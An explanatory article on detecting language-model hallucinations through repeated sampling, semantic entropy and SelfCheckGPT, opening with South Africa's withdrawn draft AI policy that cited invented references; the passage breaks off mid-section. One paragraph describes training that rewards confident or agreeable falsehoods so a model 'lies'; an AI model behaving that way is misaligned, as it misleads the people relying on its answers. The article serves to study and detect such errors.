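# Hallucination detection for high-stakes decisions: self-consistency checks, coherence scoring and their limits

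## Hallucinations, and which of them repeated questioning can reveal

Hallucination detection means estimating whether a language model's statement is false or unsupported before anyone relies on it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. These models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so the wording gives readers little warning. One large family of detection methods needs no outside reference work. A self-consistency check asks the model the same question several times and compares the answers. Coherence scoring goes further and tests whether the model's answers to reworded or related questions fit together. Because of how a model writes, both methods catch some kinds of error and miss others almost entirely.

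### A national policy with invented references

South Africa's draft national AI policy is a well-documented case of what can happen when nobody checks a document's references. Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026 and the government published it for comment on 10 April, according to the state news agency SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The draft included plans for an AI Ethics Board and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI systems. Two weeks after publication, reporters went through its 67 references. At least six were invented, according to News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), though the reporters could not determine the exact number.

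One reference was to an "AI Policy Journal", but News24 found no trace of it. Others named real journals. One listed a 2022 article on legal frameworks for AI in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, with two authors, a volume, an issue and page numbers. The journal's managing editor said it had published no such article, and nothing by anyone with the first author's surname. Editors at two more journals could not find the articles that the drafters had attributed to those journals.

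The department first described the problem as "minor referencing discrepancies" that left the substance of the policy intact. On 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft. In a statement carried by SAnews, he said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included "without proper verification", but he named no tool. About a week later the department's director-general directly blamed "the irresponsible use of AI tools" and suspended two officials while an investigation continued, according to TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026). The home affairs department had just suspended two staff over the same fault in a white paper on citizenship and immigration, which Cabinet had also approved. The government formally withdrew the AI policy in a Government Gazette of 12 June, as ITWeb reported in *SA’s draft AI policy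 officially retracted* (2026). In September Malatsi promised a new draft by March, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*.

US courts and European universities have had similar trouble, as Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) noted. Somebody exposed the South African references by looking them up. Looking up 67 references takes about an afternoon. A hospital or a benefits office that receives thousands of machine-written statements a day cannot check each one by hand, which is why people want an automatic check that picks out the statements most worth a person's time. Whether repeated questioning would have picked out these six depends on whether the same tool, given the same request again, would have produced the same references, and nobody can tell that from the finished document.

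### Why one question can get several answers

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and all the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

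P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.36. Once the model produces a wrong token, it generates the rest of the answer as a continuation of that token, which helps explain why wrong answers so often include details that fit the error.

The draws depend on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. With a different seed, the same model can give a different answer to the same question, and each answer is called a sample. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Sotorasib is a lung cancer drug that acts on one mutant form of a protein called KRAS. Given identical instructions and the question "What is the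 target of Sotorasib?", a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation. The answers differ by one letter, and a doctor who saw only one of them would have no reason to suspect that the model also gives the other.

How often the second answer appears depends on a setting called the temperature, T. The software raises each token probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one shifts weight towards the most likely token. Suppose the model gives "C" a probability of 0.7 and "D" a probability of 0.3 at the decisive letter. At temperature 1, the chance that ten samples all end in "C" is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so ten samples will almost always expose the disagreement. At temperature 0.1, raising both probabilities to the tenth power and rescaling reduces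 the probability of "D" to about 0.0002. Only about one in 500 batches of ten samples would then contain a "D".

Lowering the temperature hides the model's uncertainty without reducing it. An office that runs its model at a low temperature for tidy, repeatable output will therefore see the same answer every time and can conclude very little from that. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 1 to measure disagreement, and one more at 0.1 to represent the model's best answer, which they then marked right or wrong. They also excluded very unlikely tokens from the sampling, and they report that the method was not particularly sensitive to such details.

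### Where false answers come from

*Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), defines hallucination as fluent, grammatical content that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. Unsupported content can still be true. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. A model that answers "Charles Dickens" contradicts the source. A model that gives the right author and adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797" may well be right about the date, but the source does not contain it. The survey counts both answers as hallucinations. That seems right for anyone who has to justify a decision from a file, because a true statement with no traceable support is of little use to them.

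The term "hallucination" covers errors with different causes, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that lumping them together is unhelpful. They reserve the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. They distinguish confabulations, such as the G12D answer, from three other sources of error, which can look the same on the page.

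Some errors come from the training data. If a misconception is common in the text a model learned from, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, then that misconception is the likely continuation, and the model will produce it repeatedly.

Hallucinations also come from systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. Alansari and Luqman give the example of 5 + 5 × 5 with the answer 50, the result of adding before multiplying. A model that has learned the wrong order of operations will answer 50 on every attempt and get similar sums wrong too.

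The remaining source is the pursuit of a reward. Developers often train a model further by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. If the scoring favours a confident or agreeable falsehood over an honest "unknown", training will make the model more likely to produce the falsehood. Farquhar and colleagues write that the model "lies" in such cases, with quotation marks around the verb.

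The invented South African references look like confabulations, because there was no article to recall and many combinations of surname, title and volume number would have looked equally plausible. But this is a guess from a single output. A model can also produce the same invented reference each time, and only repeated questioning of the same tool could show which happened here.

### The assumption behind every self-consistency check

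*SELFCHECKGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) states the idea behind all these checks. A model's samples will tend to contain the same facts if it has knowledge of the subject, and to diverge and contradict one another if it is making the facts up.

Their explanation is based on token probabilities. Training text often mentions the footballer Lionel Messi, so after the words "Lionel Messi is a" the model gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread evenly over many occupations. The model still samples one at random and states it confidently, then gives a different one next time.

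Flat probabilities and falsehood are loosely linked. Manakul and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, and annotators marked each of the 1,908 sentences for accuracy. About 73% of the sentences contained some error. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83 out of 100 on a measure of how well they picked out the false sentences, compared with 73 for guessing.

Of the four sources of error, only confabulation fits the assumption. A model that has learned a misconception from its training data strongly favours that answer, just as it favours the correct one for Messi's profession, so the samples agree. Systematic reasoning failures and falsehoods that training has rewarded also tend to recur unchanged. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors, and a check that only compares samples cannot distinguish them from knowledge. Farquhar and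 colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee factuality, and they think the systematic errors need separate treatment.

The four sources are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because they are causes and a self-consistency check detects only whether the answers vary. A reasoning slip that occurs in three samples out of ten will show up as disagreement, whatever its cause. Correct answers can also vary. If a model is repeatedly asked to name a French city, its answers will differ although all of them are right, so a check that treats variation as a sign of error will raise a false alarm.

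Even where the assumption holds, disagreement between samples shows that the model's answer is unsafe to rely on but doesn't identify the correct one. If seven samples give G12C and three give G12D, the sensible response is to look up the drug. Taking the majority answer would happen to work here, but it would fail whenever the model favors a wrong answer.

The value of this kind of check therefore depends on how many of a model's errors are confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues inferred that confabulations were a principal category of error because their agreement score outperformed a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict errors from a model's internal activations and can in principle detect errors of any kind. Their evidence comes from 2023 models such as LLaMA 2 and may not carry over to larger ones. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that errors that vary between samples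 become much rarer as models grow, while self-consistent errors do not.

### How to read a detector's results

A detector is any procedure that scores how likely an answer is to be wrong. Suppose a model answers ten questions, four of them wrongly, and a detector scores each answer from 0 (no suspicion) to 1. The wrong answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. The correct ones score 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The wrong answer at 0.1 is a self-consistent error, which the model repeats in nearly every sample.

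The detector flags every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. At that threshold, the detection rate is the share of wrong answers it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct answers it flags.

| Flag every score above | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 0.35 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| 0.05 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

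Lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.35 adds only false alarms. The detector catches the self-consistent error only when it flags nearly every answer, and at that point it would be just as practical to check all ten by hand.

To summarize performance in one number without choosing a threshold, researchers usually use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here, the four wrong and six correct answers form 24 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 outranks all six correct ones, those at 0.7 and 0.6 outrank five each, and the one at 0.1 outranks one. The wrong answer therefore ranks higher in 17 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.71.

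When the test excludes the self-consistent error, the same detector ranks 16 of 18 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.89. A published AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which errors the researchers counted. Farquhar and colleagues counted every wrong answer, including kinds their method was not designed to detect, so they describe their figures as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations.

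### The screening job in order

1. Draw several samples for each question, at a temperature high enough for a second answer to appear. If the output is a long document, first break it into claims, meaning single checkable statements, and turn each claim into a question.
2. Score how far the samples agree in meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues propose, is an agreement score of this kind.
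3. Reword the question, ask related ones, and see whether the answers still fit together.
4. Run the same procedure on questions whose answers are already known, and measure its detection rate and false alarm rate there before relying on it elsewhere.
5. Bring in evidence that does not come from the same model's samples, above all for answers that have passed so far. A second model can supply it, or the first model's internal activations, or an outside source. The calls that News24 made to journal editors were a check against an outside source.
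6. Set the threshold, and hand the answer to the doctor, judge or official together with its flag and the reason for it.

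## Asking the same question several times and scoring the agreement

Drawing ten answers to a question is easier than working out how many different meanings they have, because a model will often word one fact in several ways and two different facts in nearly the same way. Semantic entropy, the best-known agreement score, groups the answers by meaning and then measures how widely they spread over the groups. Farquhar and colleagues published its present form in *Nature* in 2024, a year after an earlier version appeared at a conference.

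### Grouping answers by meaning

The grouping depends on entailment. One sentence entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, and two answers belong together only if each entails the other. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets a form of KRAS", but not the reverse, since the vaguer sentence would also be true if the drug targeted G12D. A one-way test could group the vague answer with either precise one, which might hide the disagreement that matters to a doctor.

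The comparison has to include the question. "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?", but on its own it is not a statement, so it entails nothing. The software therefore gives the question and both answers to a second model, which judges whether one answer entails the other.

The full procedure for a short answer is:

1. Draw M samples. The *Nature* study used ten.
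2. Put the first sample in a group of its own.
3. Compare the next sample with the first member of each existing group. If the two entail each other, add the sample to that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
4. Continue until every sample has a group.
5. Work out each group's share of the probability, P(C), and compute the entropy of the shares:

SE = −Σ P(C) × ln P(C), summed over all groups C

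Entropy is zero when all the answers are in one group. It is highest when the answers are spread evenly across the groups, in which case it equals the logarithm of the number of groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The discrete version of semantic entropy takes P(C) to be the fraction of the M samples that fall in group C. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial chatbots that do not reveal their token probabilities.

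### Ten answers about sotorasib

Suppose a model gives these ten answers, invented for illustration, to the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?"

| Group | Wordings | Samples | P(C) | −P(C) × ln P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | "KRAS G12C" (3), "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" (2), "The G12C mutant of KRAS" (1) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | "KRAS G12D" (2), "It targets KRAS G12D" (1) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
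| EGFR | "EGFR" (1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The last column adds up to 0.90 nats. If all ten samples had named G12C, the score would be 0, and if they had named ten different targets, it would be ln 10, or 2.30.

Entropy can also be computed over exact wordings, without grouping the answers by meaning. The table has six wordings, with three, two, one, two, one and one samples, and their entropy is 1.70. If the model gives the same answer to a second question in all ten samples but words it differently each time, the entropy over exact wordings is 2.30. The second question therefore scores as more uncertain, even though its answers all agree and the first question's answers are split between two mutations. Semantic entropy ranks them correctly, at 0.90 for the first question and 0 for the second.

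Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 a question about the construction industry. Every sampled answer named the industrial sector, but the wording varied a good deal, so entropy over wording wrongly marked the answer as a confabulation.

### When the token probabilities are available

The standard version of the score weights each sample by the probability the model gave it. Multiplying token probabilities penalises long answers, because every extra token shrinks the product. The software therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which it calculates by averaging their logarithms. It then adds these means within each group and rescales the group totals to sum to 1.

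In an example with two samples, "KRAS G12C" has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and "KRAS G12D" has 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Their geometric means are 0.71 and 0.52, which add up to more than 1, so rescaling is necessary and gives shares of 0.58 and 0.42. The entropy is 0.68 nats. The discrete version would count one sample for each answer and give 0.69 nats.

Without the length correction, the shares would be 0.71 and 0.29 and the entropy 0.60, so the correction affects the result. Farquhar and colleagues concede that it has little theoretical justification, but keep it because it works in practice. They also found that the discrete version performed about as well as the standard one, which matters more to an office that buys its model as a service than any refinement of the formula.

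### The *Nature* results

The study tested six open models: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. The researchers took 400 test questions from each of five public collections, which covered trivia, Wikipedia facts, life sciences, real Google searches and primary-school word problems. Models had to answer in one brief sentence. The researchers withheld the background passages that come with some collections because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

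Averaged over the 30 pairings of model and collection, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790. Three rivals did worse:

- Entropy without grouping, computed from the probabilities of the exact word sequences, reached 0.691.
- P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true, reached 0.698.
- A classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.687.

The first of these comparisons is the most informative because both scores use the same samples and probabilities, so the ten-point gap is a fair estimate of what grouping by meaning adds. The trained classifier lost accuracy when its training questions came from a different collection than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples, and it scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across the three model families and all sizes. P(True), however, seemed to improve as models grew,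 and the paper suggests it might become more competitive with very capable ones.

### Newer models, mostly lower scores

The models in the *Nature* study date from 2023, but three comparisons from 2026 used later ones. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) tested four small open models on trivia, search, biomedical and conversational questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol. *From Tokens to Semantics*, by Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY (2026), included commercial models up to GPT-5.4 and tasks such as reading handwritten cheques.

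| Test | Models | Samples | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Six open models from 2023 | 10 | 0.79 on average |
| Li and Du | Llama 3 and Mistral, 1 to 12 billion parameters | 10 | 0.79 to 0.81, by model |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 and Qwen3, 3 to 14 billion parameters | 5 | 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering, by model |
| Pawar and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 10 (20 for cheques) | 0.48 to 0.62, by dataset |

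Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters appears in both the second and third rows, with 0.81 in one test and 0.63 in the other, so the model's age cannot fully explain the difference. The number of samples probably cannot either. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) also drew five samples per question, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and the discrete score ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across their four datasets. On the same model, Li and colleagues found 0.66 for question answering and 0.52, close to guessing, for school maths.

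Differences in answer format may account for much of the gap. Ciosek and his co-authors followed the *Nature* protocol, which calls for short answers. OpenHalDet had the models write out their maths step by step, and its question-answering average includes multiple-choice questions and questions with a passage supplied. An entailment model that compares whole solutions may well put two in separate groups when they reach the same number by different routes. Anyone using semantic entropy on reasoning should extract the final answer first and group only that.

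In the same benchmark, a simpler method outperformed semantic entropy on question answering for all four models. Perplexity, which is calculated from the token probabilities of a single answer, reached 0.67 to 0.76 without repeated sampling.

GPT-5.4 presents a different difficulty. Pawar and colleagues found that, depending on the dataset and model, between 39% and 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers produced samples that all fell into one group, which gives a score of zero. Some of these are self-consistent errors, which no number of extra samples will expose. Others may result from how the researchers grouped the answers. They merged answers whose embeddings were close enough, rather than testing for entailment. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. On cheques, one misread digit changes the amount but hardly changes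 the embedding, so answers with different amounts could be merged.

A second score from the same experiment suggests how much the merging hurt detection. It computes entropy directly from the table of pairwise similarities, without grouping the answers. On GPT-5.4 it reached 0.77 on the cheques, where semantic entropy got 0.50, and 0.75 on summaries of financial texts, where semantic entropy got 0.49. So on those two tasks the samples differed in a useful way, and grouping them discarded that information. On the other five datasets the ungrouped score was between 0.54 and 0.67, which is still poor. The tests were small, with 30 to 200 questions per dataset, and nobody has yet run the original entailment grouping on the same answers to separate the two causes.

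### How many samples, and at what temperature

Agreement scoring can detect a rival answer only if it appears in at least one sample. If a model gives a rival answer one time in ten, five samples will miss it 59% of the time, ten samples 35% and twenty samples 12%. This is a reason to draw many samples, but in practice extra samples soon stop helping, because most questions a model gets wrong by guessing have rival answers that appear much more often than one time in ten.

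Li and Du tested the effect of the number of samples on the smallest of their models, using an agreement score of their own design. Average AUROC rose from 0.73 with three samples to 0.77 with five and 0.81 with ten, and was still 0.81 with fifty. Pawar and colleagues also got their best average with ten, although the best number varied between datasets. In a blog post about their study, Farquhar and colleagues write that about five is plenty. Ten seems the safer default where a missed error would have serious consequences, and there is little reason to use more.

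The sampling temperature is harder to choose. A low temperature hides disagreement because it concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens. *HACK* (2025) confirmed this on Mistral models, where even more hallucinations looked certain at temperature 0.5 than at 1. But a higher temperature doesn't reliably help. Pawar and colleagues varied the temperature for a classifier that combines agreement with token probabilities. On HotpotQA, where a question requires two or more facts, AUROC rose from 0.63 at temperature 0.5 to 0.71 at 1.2. On AmbigQA, a set of deliberately ambiguous questions, it fell from 0.70 to 0.46.

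AmbigQA includes the question of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and accepts 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. On a question like this, a higher temperature plausibly brings out more of the correct answers, which the score then counts as disagreement. A temperature of 1 is the usual choice and a reasonable place to start, but it needs testing on questions like the ones the office will ask.

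### How the grouping goes wrong

When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 for the launch date of BSkyB's digital television service, some samples read "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The procedure groups answers only if each entails the other, the same strict test that keeps G12C apart from G12D. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the procedure made two groups and flagged a confabulation, although the answers do not conflict. Of the three samples the study prints, one gives the year and two give the full date, a split with an entropy of 0.64 nats.

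Merging answers that disagree is worse for a screening tool than splitting answers that agree, because merging lowers the score and can let an error through without a flag. Splitting causes a false alarm, which takes up a few minutes of somebody's time. In an example of wrong merging from the researchers' blog post, the system was given a question about which organ encephalitis inflames and treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, though they are different in that context.

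No single rule fixes both, because whether a difference matters depends on the use. A year is precise enough for a trivia quiz but not for a limitation period in a court case. An office could state the required precision in the question ("give day, month and year"), which prevents some false splits. Farquhar and colleagues strongly recommend checking the grouping on actual examples from one's own use before relying on it.

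The choice of entailment model matters too. They tried DeBERTa, a small model trained to judge entailment, and general-purpose models prompted to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". They settled on GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters. Others use embeddings, often because they need less computation or cover more languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) merges answers when their embeddings, from a multilingual model, have a cosine similarity above 0.75 (1 means identical direction). *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) combines the two approaches. It first groups identical texts, then merges those with very similar embeddings, and leaves the rest to an entailment model. This reduces the number of calls to the entailment model, but an embedding threshold that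 is too loose will merge two drug names before that model can compare them.

The shortcut of comparing each sample only with the first member of a group also has a weakness. It assumes that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C, but entailment models make noisy judgements that break this rule. A model might classify "autumn 1998" as equivalent to both "October 1998" and "late 1998", but not classify those two as equivalent to each other. If "autumn 1998" comes first, all three answers form one group, and if it comes last, they form two. Li and Du point out that the score then depends on the order of the samples.

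### Counting votes instead

Answers that are numbers or option letters don't need to be grouped by meaning. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) extract the final answer from each response, treat 26 and 26.00 as equal, and compute the entropy of the counts. They call this entropy answer instability. They tested it on 130 prompts, using five samples at temperature 0.7 from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They took the most common answer as the model's answer.

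In 421 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model, all five samples agreed, and 9.5% of those answers were wrong. In the other 99, 61.6% were wrong. A rule that flags any disagreement would have caught 61 of the 101 errors (60%) and wrongly flagged 38 of the 419 correct answers (9%). It would have missed the other 40 errors because all five samples gave the same wrong answer.

AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By task type, it was 0.66 for multiple choice, 0.68 for school maths and 0.96 for following formatting instructions. The last figure deserves little weight because the software recorded only whether each response obeyed the instruction, so the score measured the stability of verdicts on correctness rather than of the answers themselves. Arana and colleagues report that their score matches semantic entropy, but on these tasks they computed semantic entropy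 by grouping answers that matched exactly, which makes the two calculations nearly the same. Their result supports skipping the entailment model for structured answers but has no bearing on free text.

Counting how many samples give the most common answer is simpler than computing entropy, and it might be enough. One way to check is to compare three splits of ten answers that each have six in the largest group.

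| Split | Winner's share | Winner's lead over second place | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 60% | 2 votes | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 3 votes | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 5 votes | 1.23 |

The top answer's share of the samples doesn't distinguish these cases. The bottom row looks safest when measured by the top answer's lead over the second most common answer, but worst when measured by entropy. Arana and colleagues prefer entropy because it accounts for the whole distribution. One could argue for either reading, since four stray answers suggest guesswork, but a single common alternative gives more reason to doubt the top answer.

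The choice of score hardly matters in the measured results. Li and Du compared scores on identical samples, and counting the number of groups gave an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.80 for semantic entropy. With five samples, there are only seven possible splits anyway. The coverage and accuracy that Arana and colleagues publish at different thresholds imply that when one sample in five disagreed, just over half of the majority answers were wrong. With more disagreement, about four in five were wrong. A single disagreeing sample is therefore reason enough to check the answer, and an official can apply that rule without knowing anything about entropy.

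### Scores that do without groups

Because hard grouping causes so many of the errors, several researchers have replaced it with degrees of similarity. They usually treat each sample as a point in a network and link every pair with a strength between 0 and 1. A sample with weak links to all the others disagrees with them. Kernel language entropy builds such a network from entailment judgements and computes an entropy from the whole network. Li and Du multiply embedding similarity by entailment in both directions, let each sample belong partly to several groups, and compute a variant of entropy with an adjustable setting.

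The averages over their four models and four datasets are:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Li and Du's own score | 0.82 |
| Strength of links in the similarity network | 0.81 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.80 |
| Number of groups | 0.79 |
| Sentence embeddings alone | 0.74 |

The gains at the top are small, and Li and Du's may be smaller than it looks because they chose the adjustable setting after seeing how it performed on the same four datasets. With the setting that corresponds to ordinary entropy, their score averaged 0.796 on the smallest model, below the 0.801 of plain semantic entropy. The loss at the bottom is more informative. Embeddings capture what a text is about, so they can miss the difference between "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D", two mutations of the same gene.

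EigenScore works from embeddings too, usually taken from the model's own internal activations, so it requires an open model. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives the formula for K samples:

EigenScore = (1/K) × ln det(G)

G is a table of the similarities between the K embeddings, with a small constant added along its diagonal, and "det" is its determinant. The determinant measures how much space the embeddings span, so it is large when they point in different directions and close to zero when they coincide. In a simplified example with two samples and a constant of 0.001, unrelated answers score about 0, answers with a similarity of 0.9 score −0.83, and identical answers score −3.11. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.64 for EigenScore on question answering in OpenHalDet, about the same as for semantic entropy.

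None of these variants is so much better that an office should start with it, except for tasks like the cheques, where answers differ by a character or two and a grouping threshold counts them as the same. Even for those tasks, comparing the extracted amounts exactly would be simpler.

### What repeated sampling costs

Sampling ten answers takes ten times as much text generation as producing one, plus the comparisons needed to group them. Grouping takes nine comparisons if all ten agree and 45 if all ten differ, because each new answer is then compared with every existing group. Each comparison needs up to two entailment calls, one per direction, so one question can require 18 to 90 calls. A thousand questions a day would require 10,000 samples and possibly tens of thousands of entailment calls, although a small model like DeBERTa can handle those calls with little computing power. Farquhar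 and colleagues estimate that using around five samples takes very roughly ten times the computing power of a plain answer.

Some researchers avoid repeated sampling by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations for a single answer. Ciosek and colleagues keep the sampling but try to learn more from each sample. Their method is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of possibilities and narrows it as evidence comes in.

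Suppose the model answers "KRAS G12C" twice in the same words. The discrete score is 0, but the token probabilities show how much probability other meanings could have. If the model gave that exact sentence a probability of 0.95, other meanings have at most 5%, and the true entropy must be close to zero. If it gave the sentence 0.2, up to 80% could belong to answers not yet sampled. The method considers many possible distributions over meanings, discards those that give any meaning less probability than the model gave its sampled wordings, and averages the entropy of the rest. The spread of these entropies shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the spread is too wide, the software draws another sample, so hard questions get more samples than easy ones.

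On average, this method reached the same AUROC with 59% of the samples, or about six instead of ten. Using six samples also reduces the maximum number of comparisons needed for grouping from 45 to 15. The method requires access to token probabilities and a set of practice questions (200 in the experiments) from which to learn how many different meanings typically occur.

The Bayesian estimate improves detection a good deal when an office can run only two samples per question, but very little when it can run five. Across three open models and four datasets, the estimate averaged an AUROC of 0.75 with two samples, compared with 0.68 for the discrete score. With five samples, the averages were 0.78 and 0.76.

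## Checking a long document claim by claim

A two-page briefing might make forty factual statements, three of them false. One agreement score for the whole document would not show an official which three to check. It would also mean very little, because two samples of a long text usually include different facts in a different order, even when the model has every fact right. Farquhar and colleagues considered regenerating each sentence of a biography from the text before it, but one sample might describe the person's family and another their profession. Entropy over such samples is high because the model could mention many things, whether or not its facts are right.

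There are two main ways to address this. SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul and colleagues, checks whether the content of each sentence appears in fresh versions of the whole text. The *Nature* method splits the document into claims, turns each claim into questions, and samples new answers to those questions.

### Comparing sentences with fresh versions of the text

SelfCheckGPT starts from the passage that needs checking and sends the same request to the model again, 20 times in the original experiments, at temperature 1. The software compares every sentence of the first passage with each of the 20 new passages, then averages the results into a score. A score near 0 means that the new passages support the sentence, and a score near 1 means that it is probably a hallucination. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison:

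- BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are from the embeddings of their words. The software finds the closest sentence in each new passage, and the score is 1 minus the average similarity.
- In the question-answering variant, one model writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. A second model answers them from the original passage and from each new one. The basic score is the share of answers that don't match.
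- The word-count variant scores a sentence by whichever of its words is rarest across all the passages. It is the cheapest of the five, and its scores can exceed 1.
- In the entailment variant, DeBERTa estimates how likely it is that each new passage contradicts the sentence.
- In the prompting variant, a language model reads a new passage and answers yes or no to whether it supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, no as 1, and anything else as 0.5.

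All of these have trouble with facts that the new passages leave out. Suppose a sentence reports a prize and a new passage never mentions it. A prompted model should answer no, since the passage doesn't support the sentence, so the silence counts as heavily as a contradiction. The entailment variant uses the formula

P(contradiction) = eᶜ / (eᶜ + eᵉ)

where c and e are DeBERTa's raw scores for contradiction and entailment. The formula drops the third possible verdict, "neutral". If DeBERTa's full verdict is 90% neutral, 8% contradiction and 2% entailment, the result is 0.8, and a passage that has no bearing on the prize looks like strong evidence against it.

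### The biography results

The researchers chose the subjects of the 238 GPT-3 passages from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. They used only the longest fifth of the articles, to avoid very obscure people. Annotators judged 40% of the sentences in the GPT-3 passages wholly false and 33% partly false.

The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, out of 100. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and the area averages precision over all detection rates. Random guessing earns a score equal to the percentage of sentences that are false, so the same score can be good in one test and poor in another.

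| Method | All false sentences | Wholly false sentences in mixed passages |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, sentence average | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 |
| Word counts | 85.6 | 41.0 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Prompting | 93.4 | 53.2 |

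Entailment and prompting are well ahead in the first column. The other three variants did worse than simply scoring each sentence by its least likely token, which needs no extra samples. The second column leaves out 32 passages that were entirely false and shows how well each detector found the wholly false sentences in the rest. That task is closer to what an office faces, and even the best variant scored only 53. When the researchers replaced GPT-3's samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, prompting's score rose to 65.

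Prompting also takes many calls to a model. Passages in this collection average eight sentences, so comparing each sentence with 20 samples takes 160 calls. Using four samples takes 32, and the correlation between whole-passage scores and human ratings fell only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

Those passage scores average the sentence scores, which works for comparing passages but not for screening them. If one sentence in a twenty-sentence report scores 1 and the others score 0, the report averages 0.05 and looks safe. A screening tool should report each sentence's score.

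### A successor, and a test on maths

*SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt three of the comparisons with newer models. On the same biographies, counting similar words together improved the word-count score by about one point. Prompting with GPT-4o scored 94 at finding false sentences, barely above the original 93. It improved more at finding accurate sentences, scoring 74 against the original 67 (guessing gets 27), so a stronger judge model may mainly save people from checking true sentences.

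The same paper adds a harder test of 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each problem, and the detectors had to judge one of them as a whole, because mathematical text is difficult to split into sentences. Only 137 of the solutions were fully correct.

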